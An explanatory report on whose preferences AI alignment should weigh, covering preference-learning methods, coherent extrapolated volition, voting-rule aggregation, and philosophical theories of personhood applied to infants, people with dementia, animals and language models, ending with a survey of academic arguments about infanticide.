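# Whose preferences an AI system should weigh: personhood, young children and people not yet born

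## What does it mean for an AI system to weigh preferences?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act according to what people intend, prefer and value. In much of this work, developers find out which of two outcomes people prefer, then train a system so that it tends to produce that outcome. An AI system weighs preferences when the rankings of many beings each influence what it does to some degree. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide whose rankings to use, how to find them out, and how much each one counts when they conflict.

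Most writing on the subject is about adults, who can read a question and answer it. Infants and young children are harder to account for. They are living humans, and they will probably live with the results for longer than the adults who make the decisions. But a newborn cannot answer any question, a two-year-old's answer may change within the minute, and philosophers disagree about whether a newborn is a person in the full moral sense. People not yet born are harder still, since there is nobody to observe. A rule that works for adults still has implications for all of these groups, even if it simply excludes them.

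### Preferences and interests

A *preference* is a being's ranking of one outcome above another. The being may state it or show it through a choice, or an observer may attribute it to the being. An *interest* is something that is good for a being, whether or not the being wants it. Beings usually prefer what is good for them, so the two are easy to confuse.

A person's preferences can conflict with her interests. For example, a toddler finds a bottle of bleach under the kitchen sink, takes it for a drink and reaches for it. She wants the bottle and will scream when her father takes it away, but it is in her interest not to swallow bleach. Hardly anyone would say he wronged her by overriding her preference to protect that interest. A household robot that learned only from her reaching and screaming would hand the bottle back.

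Adults, too, can ask for things that are not good for them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes someone who asks for orange juice without knowing that the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous. Bringing it would satisfy the request but not help the person. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B, so in a plain sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's *volition*, as opposed to his decision. On this account, much of the gap between what people ask for and what is good for them comes from missing information, and better information closes it. That is plausible for an adult who already wants to stay alive, but less clear for a toddler who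 may not understand what poison is.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) concludes that preferences are evidence about what a system should do but cannot be the final standard, because people can express preferences that are prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating. However, a system that overrides preferences risks paternalism. Yudkowsky thinks that humans should rarely act on guesses about what a friend "really" wants, because the guesses are unreliable and the temptation to run other people's lives for their own good is strong. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the friend's decision should stand. He says society recognises some exceptions, such as between parents and children, but he calls them dangerous.

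### Setting the aims and being cared for

A *moral patient* is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Many philosophers hold that *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is enough to make a being a moral patient. A *person* is a being with the full moral status normally given to adult humans, and theories differ on what gives a being that status. Most people would consider a dog a moral patient but not a person.

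In law, *standing* is the right to take part in a case. In this report, a being has standing if developers use its preferences or views to set an AI system's aims. A system can also protect the good of a being that has no standing, just as a city can outlaw cruelty to dogs without letting them vote.

Arbital relies on this difference to explain why a superintelligence might take its aims from humans and not from other mammals. Such a system would still protect animals if humans would, on reflection, want them protected, whereas the wishes animals would have if they were more intelligent and better informed might be very strange. The entry also concedes that this reasoning, taken alone, would justify too much, because a project's own staff could use it to take aims only from themselves while promising to care about everybody else.

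*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes a similar distinction. It uses "principals" to mean those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, as distinct from those whose interests Claude should give weight to. When Claude negotiates on someone's behalf, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side but not represent that side's interests.

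An AI system might treat a newborn only as someone to care for, keeping her fed and safe without letting her preferences shape its aims. How well this serves her depends on who does the caring. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that excluding children may do little harm as long as their parents have standing, because parents invest heavily in their children. He is more worried about future generations, whose interests people tend to discount, and about livestock. Robots already manage some farm animals, and a robot that learned its values only from humans could continue whatever treatment its owners now tolerate.

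### Two methods

The method that developers have used most widely is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe its steps. Human annotators, often recruited through online platforms for paid piecework, see two answers that a language model has given to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a function r that gives every answer a numerical score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often annotators choose one answer over the other. In the most common version,

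P(annotator prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of one point predicts that about 73% of annotators will choose the higher-scoring answer. In the last step, developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the method treats annotators as interchangeable. When two annotators disagree, it treats their disagreement as random error around a common truth, although they may have different values.

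*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability, should act on what humans would agree in wanting if they knew more and thought better. The definition's opening clauses describe how to improve, or extrapolate, what somebody wants. The system works out what people would want if they "knew more", as when Fred learns where the diamond is. It also considers what they would want if they "thought faster", and so noticed a simpler plan that would otherwise have taken another week of reflection to find. The next condition is that they were more the people they wish to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, then killing Steve is not part of his volition. Finally, the system supposes that people had grown up further together, arguing with and influencing one another,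 because Yudkowsky does not want the judgement of someone who made every decision "alone in a padded cell".

Other clauses govern how the improved wishes combine. The system acts where they converge and support each other, and leaves options open where they diverge. Strength matters as well as numbers, so a clear, strong preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. Preventing an outcome should take less agreement than bringing one about. Under the closing clauses, the system should extrapolate and interpret people's wishes as they would wish it to, even if that means replacing the procedure. CEV starts from a set of beings called its *extrapolation base*. For Yudkowsky this is humankind, but who belongs in it is a separate dispute. Arbital's later version presents CEV as a target for developers who already know how to align a very advanced system, and warns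 against trying it on the first such system.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum observes that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has the structure of *social choice*, the economists' term for a procedure that derives a group decision from individual views. Conitzer and colleagues see the same structure in training on human feedback. Baum finds three reasons for basing AI systems on social choice. First, people should have a say in what affects them, and, as Yudkowsky puts it, programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Second, designers may want to avoid doing ethics themselves and leave it to society. Third, they may hope that a crowd judges better than an individual. Baum sets the third reason aside because "better" needs a standard, which the crowd being judged cannot supply.

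The other two reasons are complicated by three decisions that every such procedure requires. One is *standing*, or whose views to include. A self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants may learn to go fast, while everyone outside breathes the exhaust. Baum cites a study in which energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. Children are a much larger case. Elections routinely exclude them, and about a quarter of all people alive when Baum wrote were under 15.

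*Measurement* is the procedure for finding out what those with standing prefer. Different procedures give different answers even for one adult. An environmentalist who drives fast will teach a car one preference through her driving and another through a questionnaire, and either could be her true view. Baum also points to a review of 41 studies of how steeply people discount the future. The estimated rates ran from −6%, which makes later gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes later gains worth nothing, and much of the spread appears to come from the method of asking. *Whose Preferences?*, a chapter from a Stanford course on machine learning, notes that a long, careful review of a scientific paper may reflect the reviewer's expertise or only their spare time, so a system that infers preferences from behaviour will misread those whose circumstances differ. A being that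 cannot take part at all needs a *proxy*, someone who reports or decides on its behalf. Conitzer and colleagues mention small children as stakeholders who might need one.

*Aggregation* is the rule that combines many rankings into one. It can look like bookkeeping, but the same votes can produce different winners under different rules. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

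| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its ballots to those voters' next choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time, and the results form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The rule discards the narrowest victory, A's over B, so B wins. Each option therefore wins under one of these three respectable rules.

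A developer may choose one of these rules without ever thinking about voting. Halpern and colleagues set out a proof that the standard reward model, given unlimited comparisons and free to assign any score to any answer, ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. This ranking favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. Whether it should is an ethical question, which developers settle by using the standard training formula, even if they never consider it.

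### Why designers cannot leave the question to the machine

Baum argues that designers cannot simply "let the AI figure it out", because the three decisions determine how the AI would figure it out. Suppose a capable system tried to settle whether infants should have standing by finding out what people think. It would have to ask somebody, and whoever it asked would already have standing, at least on that question. It would also need a way of recording and combining their answers already in place. The designer could add an earlier round in which people vote on who should be asked, but that round would need voters too, so however many rounds there are, somebody has to choose the first voters without a vote.

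Democracies have also had to decide whose preferences count. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when an all-male electorate voted to include them.

Seth Baum concludes that designers cannot avoid ethics by turning to social choice. The fairness argument for asking people survives in a weaker form, since asking still reduces how much designers impose, but it does not tell them whom to ask. Programming in a fixed moral theory does not avoid the problem either, because a system built to maximise welfare must still include future people in its sums or leave them out. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) agree that collecting preferences moves the moral choices rather than removing them, and add that it often hides them inside a trained model. For systems that make recommendations to groups, *Who Chooses How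 Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) distinguishes the ability to apply a given rule correctly from the authority to choose the rule, which that ability does not confer.

The argument shows that somebody must make a first choice, but not that the choice matters much. If every reasonable starting point led to the same place, designers could pick any of them. Yudkowsky's answer, written well before Baum's paper, addresses this gap. He offers CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure for finding out what procedure people would want in its place. The programmers "do not need to get the dynamic exactly right the first time", because the procedure can rewrite itself. They could start from the billions of humans now alive and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to admit chimpanzees in the next round. He prefers a collective start for the same reason, since a collective procedure can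 later choose to give each individual separate control, while a procedure that begins with separate control has no way to make a collective choice to change.

The history of voting rights gives this reply some support, since an electorate that wrongly excluded people did eventually let them in. But people excluded at the start have no say in whether they are included later. Yudkowsky accepts that a revision could also remove people, since if humanity split into blocs of 80% and 20%, the larger bloc might vote to disenfranchise the smaller. He calls this "a real possibility" but declines to prohibit it in advance, because he thinks programmers who wrote in their own list of rights would be taking over the world. The most he allows is a "Last Judge", whom somebody would have to choose, and who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the system off.

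He also grants that different starting points may lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. This seems the more serious gap, because meeting its own standard is then no evidence that a procedure started in the right place. If a procedure started with adults alone, only adults would decide whether to include infants, and they might include them or conclude after long reflection that they had been right to leave them out.

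## What makes a being a person?

Adults who left infants out of such a procedure might argue that infants are not persons and so lack full moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, philosophers usually take that status to consist mainly of a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even to save several others. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help it and to treat it fairly. These reasons exist for the being's own sake and apply to everyone. A father has a special duty not to kill his daughter because he is her father, but her moral status gives everyone, including strangers, a reason not to kill her.

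Most people think that a seven-year-old has full moral status and that her parents may still overrule her, for example by sending her to bed. So even a proof that young children are persons would settle only how much protection they are due, not whether an AI system should take any of its aims from them.

Outside philosophy, most people believe that infants, and adults with even severe cognitive impairments, have full moral status as long as they are conscious, and that most animals do not. The entry calls this the commonsense view. It is very hard to justify because a newborn can do less than an adult dog, so a defender has to find something morally relevant that newborns have and dogs lack. The entry concludes that no existing theory fully does this.

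### What a person can do

The oldest approach defines a person by a mental ability. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke defines a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection that "can consider itself as itself" at different times and places. He distinguishes a person from a *man*, meaning a living human body. In Locke's view, a parrot that could discuss philosophy would be a very intelligent parrot, not a man, and a human who never had more reason than a parrot would still be a man.

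Locke wanted to know whom we can justly reward and punish. If Socrates awake shares no consciousness with Socrates asleep, he argues, then punishing the waking Socrates for the sleeper's thoughts is like punishing someone for what his twin did. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that morality, for Locke, concerns rational beings and not a biological species. This gives him a reason to define a person by consciousness, but it makes dementia a very hard case. A man who can no longer remember anything he did at forty is the same man he was then but, on Locke's account, not the same person. If he can no longer think of himself as lasting through time, he does not fit Locke's definition of a person, and neither does a newborn.

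Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), looks at the will instead. Many animals want things, but he thinks only humans also want to have, or not to have, certain desires. Yudkowsky's Fred, who hates Steve but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, has a second-order desire of this kind. Someone who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act has what Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition*, which he considers essential to being a person.

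Frankfurt illustrates this with two drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. One hates the craving and fights it, but always gives in. The other follows whichever desire is strongest and never asks whether he would rather have a different one. Frankfurt calls the second addict a *wanton*. A wanton may be clever and plan carefully how to get the drug, but he does not care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt counts all nonhuman animals with desires as wantons, along with "all very young children".

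This captures something that adults value in themselves, but Frankfurt's essay is about free will, and he does not argue in it that wantons have weaker moral claims. A three-year-old who grabs a biscuit without wondering whether she ought to want it can still be seriously wronged. Anyone who uses Frankfurt's test to decide moral status has to argue separately that those who fail it have weaker claims.

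Daniel Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood*, brings several of these ideas together. He discusses six conditions, each of which he thinks a person must meet:

1. It is rational.
2. Others can attribute mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to it.
3. Others take a certain attitude toward it, which includes explaining what it does by those beliefs and desires.
4. It can take the same attitude toward them.
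5. It can communicate in language.
6. It is conscious of itself in a special way.

The first three conditions come together and are easy to meet. A gardener can predict that a potted ivy will grow around a corner by supposing it "wants" light, so even ivy meets them to a very small degree. The others are more demanding, and each builds on the one before. Speech, for example, requires thoughts about other people's thoughts. If a man tells his wife that their daughter has broken the china, he wants her to believe it and to recognise that he wants this. If he leaves the pieces where she will see them, he has not told her anything, because she can draw the conclusion without noticing that he meant her to. Self-consciousness comes last because, for Dennett, it involves questioning and persuading oneself as one would another person. It matters morally because we can sensibly hold someone responsible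 only if she can give reasons for her actions and change course when she hears better ones.

It can be hard to tell whether an animal meets the fourth condition. A man told Dennett about his dog, who wanted the chair he was sitting in. She scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She may have meant him to believe that she wanted to go out. Dennett thinks it more likely that she had only learned that scratching makes him walk to the door.

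Nobody is fully rational, so even healthy adults don't meet all six of Dennett's conditions in their strict form. He concludes that a person is an ideal that real beings only approach, and that any "passing grade" would be arbitrary. He observes that society denies infants personhood, or at least crucial elements of it, but his theory gives no way to decide how far a child must develop before she counts as a person. A three-year-old, for example, can talk and bargain but has barely begun to examine her own motives.

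Mary Anne Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, is more willing to give verdicts. She argues that people confuse two meanings of "human": belonging to our species, and being a full member of the moral community. To separate them, she imagines a space traveller who meets unfamiliar creatures and has to decide whether they are people or a possible source of food. She suggests that he should look for five traits:

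- consciousness, and especially the capacity to feel pain
- reasoning, meaning a developed ability to solve new and fairly complex problems
- activity that the being motivates itself
- communication on indefinitely many topics
- self-awareness.

In Warren's view, a person need not have all five traits. She thinks consciousness and reasoning may be enough, and her argument about abortion needs only the claim that a being with none of the traits is not a person.

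The space traveller is probably the best argument for basing personhood on abilities. Hardly anyone thinks he may eat intelligent creatures because they are not human. But this shows only that a being can be a person without being human, not that a human can fail to be a person, since the traveller never meets a human who lacks the traits. *Warren on persons*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, makes the related objection that many opponents of abortion think being human is enough for moral rights, and it is not clear why Warren's list should change their minds. The notes add that a patient in a coma has none of the five traits, yet we do not think anyone may kill him.

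Warren's list is hard to apply consistently to newborns. She says that even a fully developed fetus is less like a person than the average fish is. In a 1982 postscript replying to critics who said her argument would permit infanticide, she accepts that a newborn is not much more like a person than a nine-month fetus. Yet she also calls newborns "so very close to being persons" that killing one requires a very strong justification, as killing a chimpanzee or a dolphin does. It is hard to see how all of these claims can be true. She offers no scale for the five traits, so these comparisons cannot be checked.

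Why should mental abilities give anyone a special status? Followers of Kant argue that whoever rationally values anything must also value their own power to choose, and must therefore respect that power in others. Contractualists, who see morality as the rules rational beings would agree to live by, say it protects those who can make and keep agreements. Both answers work well for healthy adults but do not directly cover infants. Some contractualists reply that parents would reject any agreement that left their children unprotected. That may well be true, but critics doubt that the protection would exist for the children's own sake.

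### Belonging to a kind, and growing into one

The easiest way to include every infant is to say that being human is enough to make someone a person. This matches what most people believe, and nobody has to test a baby's mind. But it is hard to explain why species should matter. Imagine that Martians are as intelligent as humans, but one Martian and one human have the same severe cognitive impairment. If only humans are persons by birth, the impaired human is a person and the impaired Martian is not, even though their minds are alike.

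Some philosophers respond by including every member of any species whose normal members are rational, so the impaired Martian qualifies too. Jeff McMahan's "Superchimps" example shows a remaining problem. Suppose scientists enhance some chimpanzees until they think as well as people do. If they came to outnumber the ordinary chimpanzees, the norm for the species would change, and the ordinary ones would gain a higher status although nothing about them had changed. Species membership also depends on facts such as parentage and DNA, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no good explanation of why these should matter when an individual lacks the abilities that make the species special. Some people also find it hard to accept that the theory gives full moral status to a baby born without the higher parts of the brain, who will never be conscious.

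According to potential theories, a being is a person if it has sophisticated mental abilities or can develop them while remaining the same individual. Unlike a dog, a newborn will normally learn to reason and make plans. This potential explains why a newborn's death seems such a great loss, even though she cannot yet do either.

Joel Feinberg objects that the potential to become something does not usually give someone the rights that come with being it. A potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. Defenders of potential can reply that it often gives someone some claims. Children cannot vote, but adults would wrong them by failing to prepare them to vote. This seems right, but it supports a duty to protect a child's development more than treating her as though she had already developed.

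Warren uses another story about her space traveller to challenge the moral importance of potential personhood. Aliens capture him and plan to turn the cells of his body into hundreds of thousands of new people. She thinks he may escape, even if he would lose only a day of freedom by staying. If she is right, merely potential people have very weak claims against actual ones. Still, a newborn differs from a cell in the traveller's body because she already exists as an individual and can feel pain. David Boonin's theory relies on a similar difference. He thinks a being has full moral status if it has a future like ours and conscious desires that it can satisfy only by living into that future. A two-year-old who wants avocado tomorrow meets this condition, but an early fetus does not.

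Theories based on potential do worst with people whose abilities will not develop or return, such as adults with advanced dementia. A defender could say that having had the abilities once is enough, but it is not clear why, and this would not help someone who never had them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* lists another option, granting full status as a kind of "courtesy". That might protect people well in practice, though it sounds like something others could withdraw.

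### A minimum that everyone shares

People differ widely in intelligence and self-control, so any theory that starts from abilities has to explain why all adults are equal. John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, answers with the idea of a *range property*. All the points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are nearer to the centre. Similarly, Rawls thinks that everyone who has at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good has an equal claim to justice, however far above the minimum they are. He includes those whose capacity is still undeveloped, so infants count, and their parents or guardians exercise their rights for them.

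Critics ask why having the minimum capacity for a sense of justice should matter so much when having more of it makes no difference. Rawls has a good reply when the question is how to share the benefits and burdens of social cooperation. Cooperation needs people who can understand fair terms and keep to them, but someone who is unusually good at this has not earned a larger share. It is less obvious that the same reasoning explains why killing is wrong. Rawls also leaves open what to say about people who will never have a sense of justice, and they are the hardest case for his view.

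Rawls describes how children acquire a sense of justice. If parents plainly love a child and look after her good, she comes to love them. Later she forms ties of trust with people who do their part in groups she belongs to. Eventually she becomes attached to just institutions, as she sees that they benefit her and those she cares about. So the ability Rawls looks for develops only if other people treat the child well from the start.

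### Being brought up by persons

Relational theories give this kind of connection a larger role. Eva Kittay argues that being someone's child is enough for full moral status, which covers every newborn and every severely disabled adult. Robert Nozick suggests that humans may owe special treatment to members of their own species, much as parents do to their own children. These theories describe fairly well how people come to feel responsible for one another. However, moral status is supposed to give everyone a reason to protect whoever has it, and a relationship gives reasons mainly to those who are in it. If a baby's protection came only from her ties to other humans, a Martian with no such ties would have no reason to spare her.

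Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on moral status, tried to solve this problem in 2014. They start from how people learn by doing. A beginner who slowly presses the right piano keys is already doing an incomplete version of what a pianist does, because she is trying to master the instrument. Jaworska and Tannenbaum think something similar happens when a father and his baby take turns smiling. He is raising her to become someone who can reason, and as part of that project their game is an incomplete version of following a rule. In their view, the baby therefore already has a sophisticated ability in incomplete form. She needs a partner to use it, as a squash player does, but the ability is hers, so it can give a reason to everyone.

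This works only if the caretaker can reasonably have that aim and the activity is a feasible step toward it. Dogs do not qualify, because a dog can live a full life without learning to reason, and no amount of play will teach it to. A human with a severe impairment may never learn to reason either, but Jaworska and Tannenbaum argue that her caretaker must still want her to flourish as a human being and can use that standard to choose the next best goal.

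Of the theories here, this one probably comes closest to the commonsense view, but it has two weaknesses. It gives babies a higher status than dogs but, as its authors accept, does not show that they have full status. It also depends on what babies do with the people who care for them, and newborns do very little. They usually start to smile back only after several weeks. A defender could say that a newborn has the ability before she uses it, but that brings the theory closer to one about potential.

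### Is sentience enough?

Timothy Furlan argues against Warren that personhood is less obviously central to full moral rights than she assumes. Some philosophers, most famously Peter Singer, go further and make sentience, rather than personhood, the basic requirement for counting morally. Singer argues that a being has interests only if it can feel pleasure or pain, and that equal interests deserve equal consideration no matter whose they are. So if an injection hurts a newborn and a chimpanzee equally, their pain matters equally.

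Equal consideration allows for different treatment. An adult who has plans for next year loses more by dying than a bird does, so killing the adult is usually worse. Singer also allows that self-conscious beings, because they have additional interests, may have rights that merely conscious beings lack. Other philosophers add that the life ahead of a baby gives her more to lose than a cat has.

This view is strong because it is hard to believe that a pain matters less when the one who feels it cannot do arithmetic. Its hardest case is an infant with a fatal disease who will die before she learns to reason. Her interests may be no greater than a dog's, and if so, the view gives no reason to put her before the dog, though most people are sure there is one. Many defenders of equal consideration accept this conclusion and say that common sense is wrong about animals.

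### Six cases

The table applies each theory to the same six beings. "Yes" means the being is a person, and an asterisk marks a verdict that depends on disputed facts. The rows for Locke and Frankfurt rest on the assumption that a person in their sense has full moral status, which neither set out to show. In the last row, "counts" means the being's interests deserve equal consideration.

| Theory | Healthy adult | Three-year-old | Newborn | Adult with advanced dementia | Chimpanzee | Present-day language model |
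|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of oneself over time (Locke) | Yes | Probably* | No | Probably not* | Unclear* | Unclear* |
| Second-order volitions (Frankfurt) | Yes | Probably not* | No | Probably not* | No | Unclear* |
| Six conditions (Dennett) | Nearly | Partly | No | Partly* | No | Unclear* |
| Five traits (Warren) | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear* | Nearly | Unclear* |
| Human species | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
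| Rational kind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear* | Unclear* |
| Potential | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless past abilities count | Probably not* | Unclear* |
| Range property (Rawls) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Left open | Probably not* | Unclear* |
| Rearing (Jaworska and Tannenbaum) | Yes | Higher than a dog, perhaps full | Higher than a dog, perhaps full* | Higher than a dog, perhaps full* | Probably not* | Unclear* |
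| Sentience (Singer) | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Unclear* |

The newborn column has only one asterisk. People who disagree about whether a newborn is a person mostly agree about what she can do, so better research on infants would not end the disagreement. Unresolved facts matter more to the debates about dementia and chimpanzees. Someone with advanced dementia may keep more self-awareness than she can express, and researchers still disagree about how well chimpanzees understand other minds and their own futures.

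For language models, nearly every verdict depends on facts that nobody has established. Ward reviewed the evidence in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) and found it mixed. Models did better than humans on some tests of understanding what other people believe, but their results could change with the wording of the prompt. In another experiment, models trained to make risky choices could describe this tendency in themselves, although the training data never mentioned it. Ward knew of no study of whether a model can reflect on its own goals and change them, the ability closest to what Frankfurt requires.

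That review dates from January 2025, and models have since become much better at reasoning and at working on their own. They now clearly have the reasoning that Warren's second trait requires, and they can communicate about almost anything. Whether they are conscious is still disputed, and being better at mathematics does not show that a model can feel pain. If Warren is right that consciousness and reasoning are enough, whether language models are persons depends almost entirely on whether they are conscious. She wrote in 1973 that people in the next century should be ready to recognise self-aware computers as persons.

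Language models also raise new problems for these theories. A potential theory depends on whether a being can develop while remaining the same individual, and it is unclear whether a model is still the same individual after its developers retrain it. Jaworska and Tannenbaum's theory is even harder to apply. Developers train a model to reason, and its clumsy early attempts are feasible steps toward that aim. This may be enough like raising a child to qualify, or the theory may require a caretaker who wants the learner to flourish for its own sake.

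### Thresholds and degrees

Sentience, reasoning and self-awareness all come in degrees. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that a theory of moral status must therefore justify both which property a being needs and how much of it. A machine that applied such a theory would need a definite rule for how much is enough.

On a *threshold view*, every being with enough of the relevant property has the same moral status. On a *degree view*, also called a scalar view, a being's status rises with how much of the property it has. Warren combines the two, holding that all persons have full and equal rights and that a being that falls short of personhood has a stronger right to life the more it resembles a person.

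Suppose that c is a being's score for some mental ability, from 0 to 100, and t is the score needed for full status. The three rules could then look like this:

- Threshold: status is 1 if c ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.
- Degree: status is c / 100.
- Combined: status is c / t up to a maximum of 1.

The scores below are invented, and t is 40. A being that gets a zero lacks full status, but it might have a lower status for some other reason.

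| Being | Score | Threshold | Degree | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adult | 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second adult | 80 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Three-year-old | 44 | 1 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Dog | 12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Newborn | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Under a pure degree rule, where status rises with ability, a less able adult has a weaker right not to be killed than a more able one. Most people reject this implication, which is the main reason to prefer a threshold above which everyone has equal status. But a threshold also needs a defence. Richard Arneson compares an ordinary adult with a being that can make only a few simple choices in its whole life. If the ability to choose gives people their status, it is strange that having so much more of it makes no difference.

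The threshold rule also turns small differences into large ones. If a developer raised t from 40 to 50, the three-year-old would fall from 1 to 0 under the threshold rule but only from 1 to 0.88 under the combined rule. Nobody knows exactly where t should be, and any measurement of a child's abilities will contain errors. A designer therefore has some reason to prefer the combined rule, which keeps adults equal without letting a few points change a child's weight so much.

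None of the three rules ranks the newborn above the dog. Lowering t to 10 would give both of them full status. To rank the newborn higher, a designer would have to score something other than her present abilities, such as her species, her future or her place in a family.

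## Are infants persons, and does it matter?

Philosophers who base personhood on present mental abilities face a short argument about newborns:

1. A person must be aware of herself as someone who lasts through time.
2. Newborns do not have this awareness.
3. So newborns are not persons.
4. Only persons have a serious right to life.
5. So newborns do not have a serious right to life.

Anyone who accepts premises 1, 2 and 4 has to accept the rest. Most people are sure that 5 is false, so they need to decide which premise to give up. A few philosophers accept 5 instead.

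Hardly anyone disputes premise 2. Psychologists often test self-awareness by checking whether a child recognises herself in a mirror, and *Beyond Infanticide* (Rodger, Blackshaw and Miller, 2018) reports that children do not usually pass until they are 18 to 24 months old. The test is crude. In a study of children aged 18 to 20 months, more than half of the German, Greek and Costa Rican children passed but only 4% of the Cameroonian children did, which does not mean that Cameroonian toddlers are less likely to be persons. Children do not see themselves as lasting through time until they are three or four. If premise 1 requires this, it excludes many toddlers as well as newborns.

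### Tooley's argument

The best-known defence of premises 1 and 4 comes from Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*. He uses "person" to mean a being with a serious right to life, and then asks what a being needs in order to have that right. His argument has five steps:

1. Rights depend on wants. If a man asks his neighbour to burn down his old shed, the neighbour does not violate his rights by burning it. So to have a right to something is, roughly, to be able to want it, and for others to have a duty not to take it away if you do.
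2. The right to life protects a mind, not just a body. Suppose a machine replaced all of an adult's memories, beliefs and character traits with different ones. His body would still be alive, but the machine would have destroyed somebody. What he has a right to is his continued existence as a subject of experiences.
3. Wants depend on concepts. To want an apple is to want it to be true that you eat one, and nobody can want something to be true without understanding it.
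4. So a being can want to go on existing only if it has the concept of a self that continues, and believes that it is one.
5. A newborn has no such concept, so she has no right to life.

Tooley admits that the first step is too simple. A man in a passing depression may say he wants to die, a sleeping woman may want nothing at all, and someone whose captors have conditioned him may want to be a slave, yet all three keep their rights. Tooley therefore counts what a being *would* want now if it were not emotionally disturbed, temporarily unconscious or conditioned. He thinks this makes no difference to newborns, because they lack the concepts needed to want to live, which the sleeping woman already has.

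It is unclear whether Tooley can limit his exceptions in this way. A newborn would also want to live if she understood what living was. Tooley does not count this hypothetical want, but he required the concept because he thought rights depend on wants, and his exceptions already weaken that link.

Marquis (1989) argues in *Why Abortion is Immoral* that we want to live because life contains good things, so the desire to live can't be what makes an early death a misfortune. If it were, we could remove the misfortune by changing what the dying person wants, which is absurd. He also borrows an example from John Stevens to argue that people can have a right to something they cannot conceive of, such as a medical procedure covered by their insurance policy.

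Tooley discusses a similar case, in which a young child inherits an estate. He says the child has no right to it yet but will acquire one, and that nobody else has a right to it in the meantime. This is consistent, but if a guardian spent the money, most people would say he had stolen it from the child.

Persson (1986) objects that Tooley dismisses simpler kinds of consciousness too quickly. Tooley asserts that killing an organism with rudimentary consciousness is no more wrong than killing one with none. A newborn can feel warmth and pain, so whether killing one is wrong depends heavily on this assertion, and a reader who does not already share it has little reason to accept it.

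### Who accepts the conclusion?

Tooley himself accepts that infanticide can be permissible, and suspects that the usual horror at it is a taboo. He suggests permitting it for a short period, such as a week after birth, until psychologists find out when a child first has the concept of a continuing self. According to an abstract of his argument, this conclusion is tentative because studies of brain development could change it.

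According to Rodger and colleagues, several other philosophers accept some form of infanticide. Helga Kuhse and Peter Singer defend it for certain severely disabled infants whose lives they believe are unlikely to be worth living. Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva go further in a 2013 article and argue that killing a newborn could be permissible wherever abortion would be, including when the child would have an acceptable life but would threaten her family's well-being. Joel Feinberg agrees that infants are not persons but thinks infanticide is wrong because it would weaken a kindness toward infants that is useful to society.

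Räsänen, in *Why Pro-Life Arguments Still Are Not Convincing*, defends Giubilini and Minerva against their critics, but does not claim that killing healthy newborns is harmless or permissible. There may be strong reasons not to kill a being even if it has no right to life. He cites Lindsey Porter's example of the tree lobster, a large and very rare insect that has no right to life but that nobody should kill, because so few are left. The example shows that premise 5 does not by itself permit infanticide. It is less reassuring when applied to babies, since people protect tree lobsters to preserve biodiversity, not for the insects' own sake.

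Other philosophers think the conclusion refutes the view of personhood behind it. Marquis complains that theories of personhood need a special explanation of why killing the young is wrong, and that people find these explanations plausible only because they badly want them to work. Beard and Lynch (2013), in *Personhood, harm and interest*, call Giubilini and Minerva's view of personhood indefensible.

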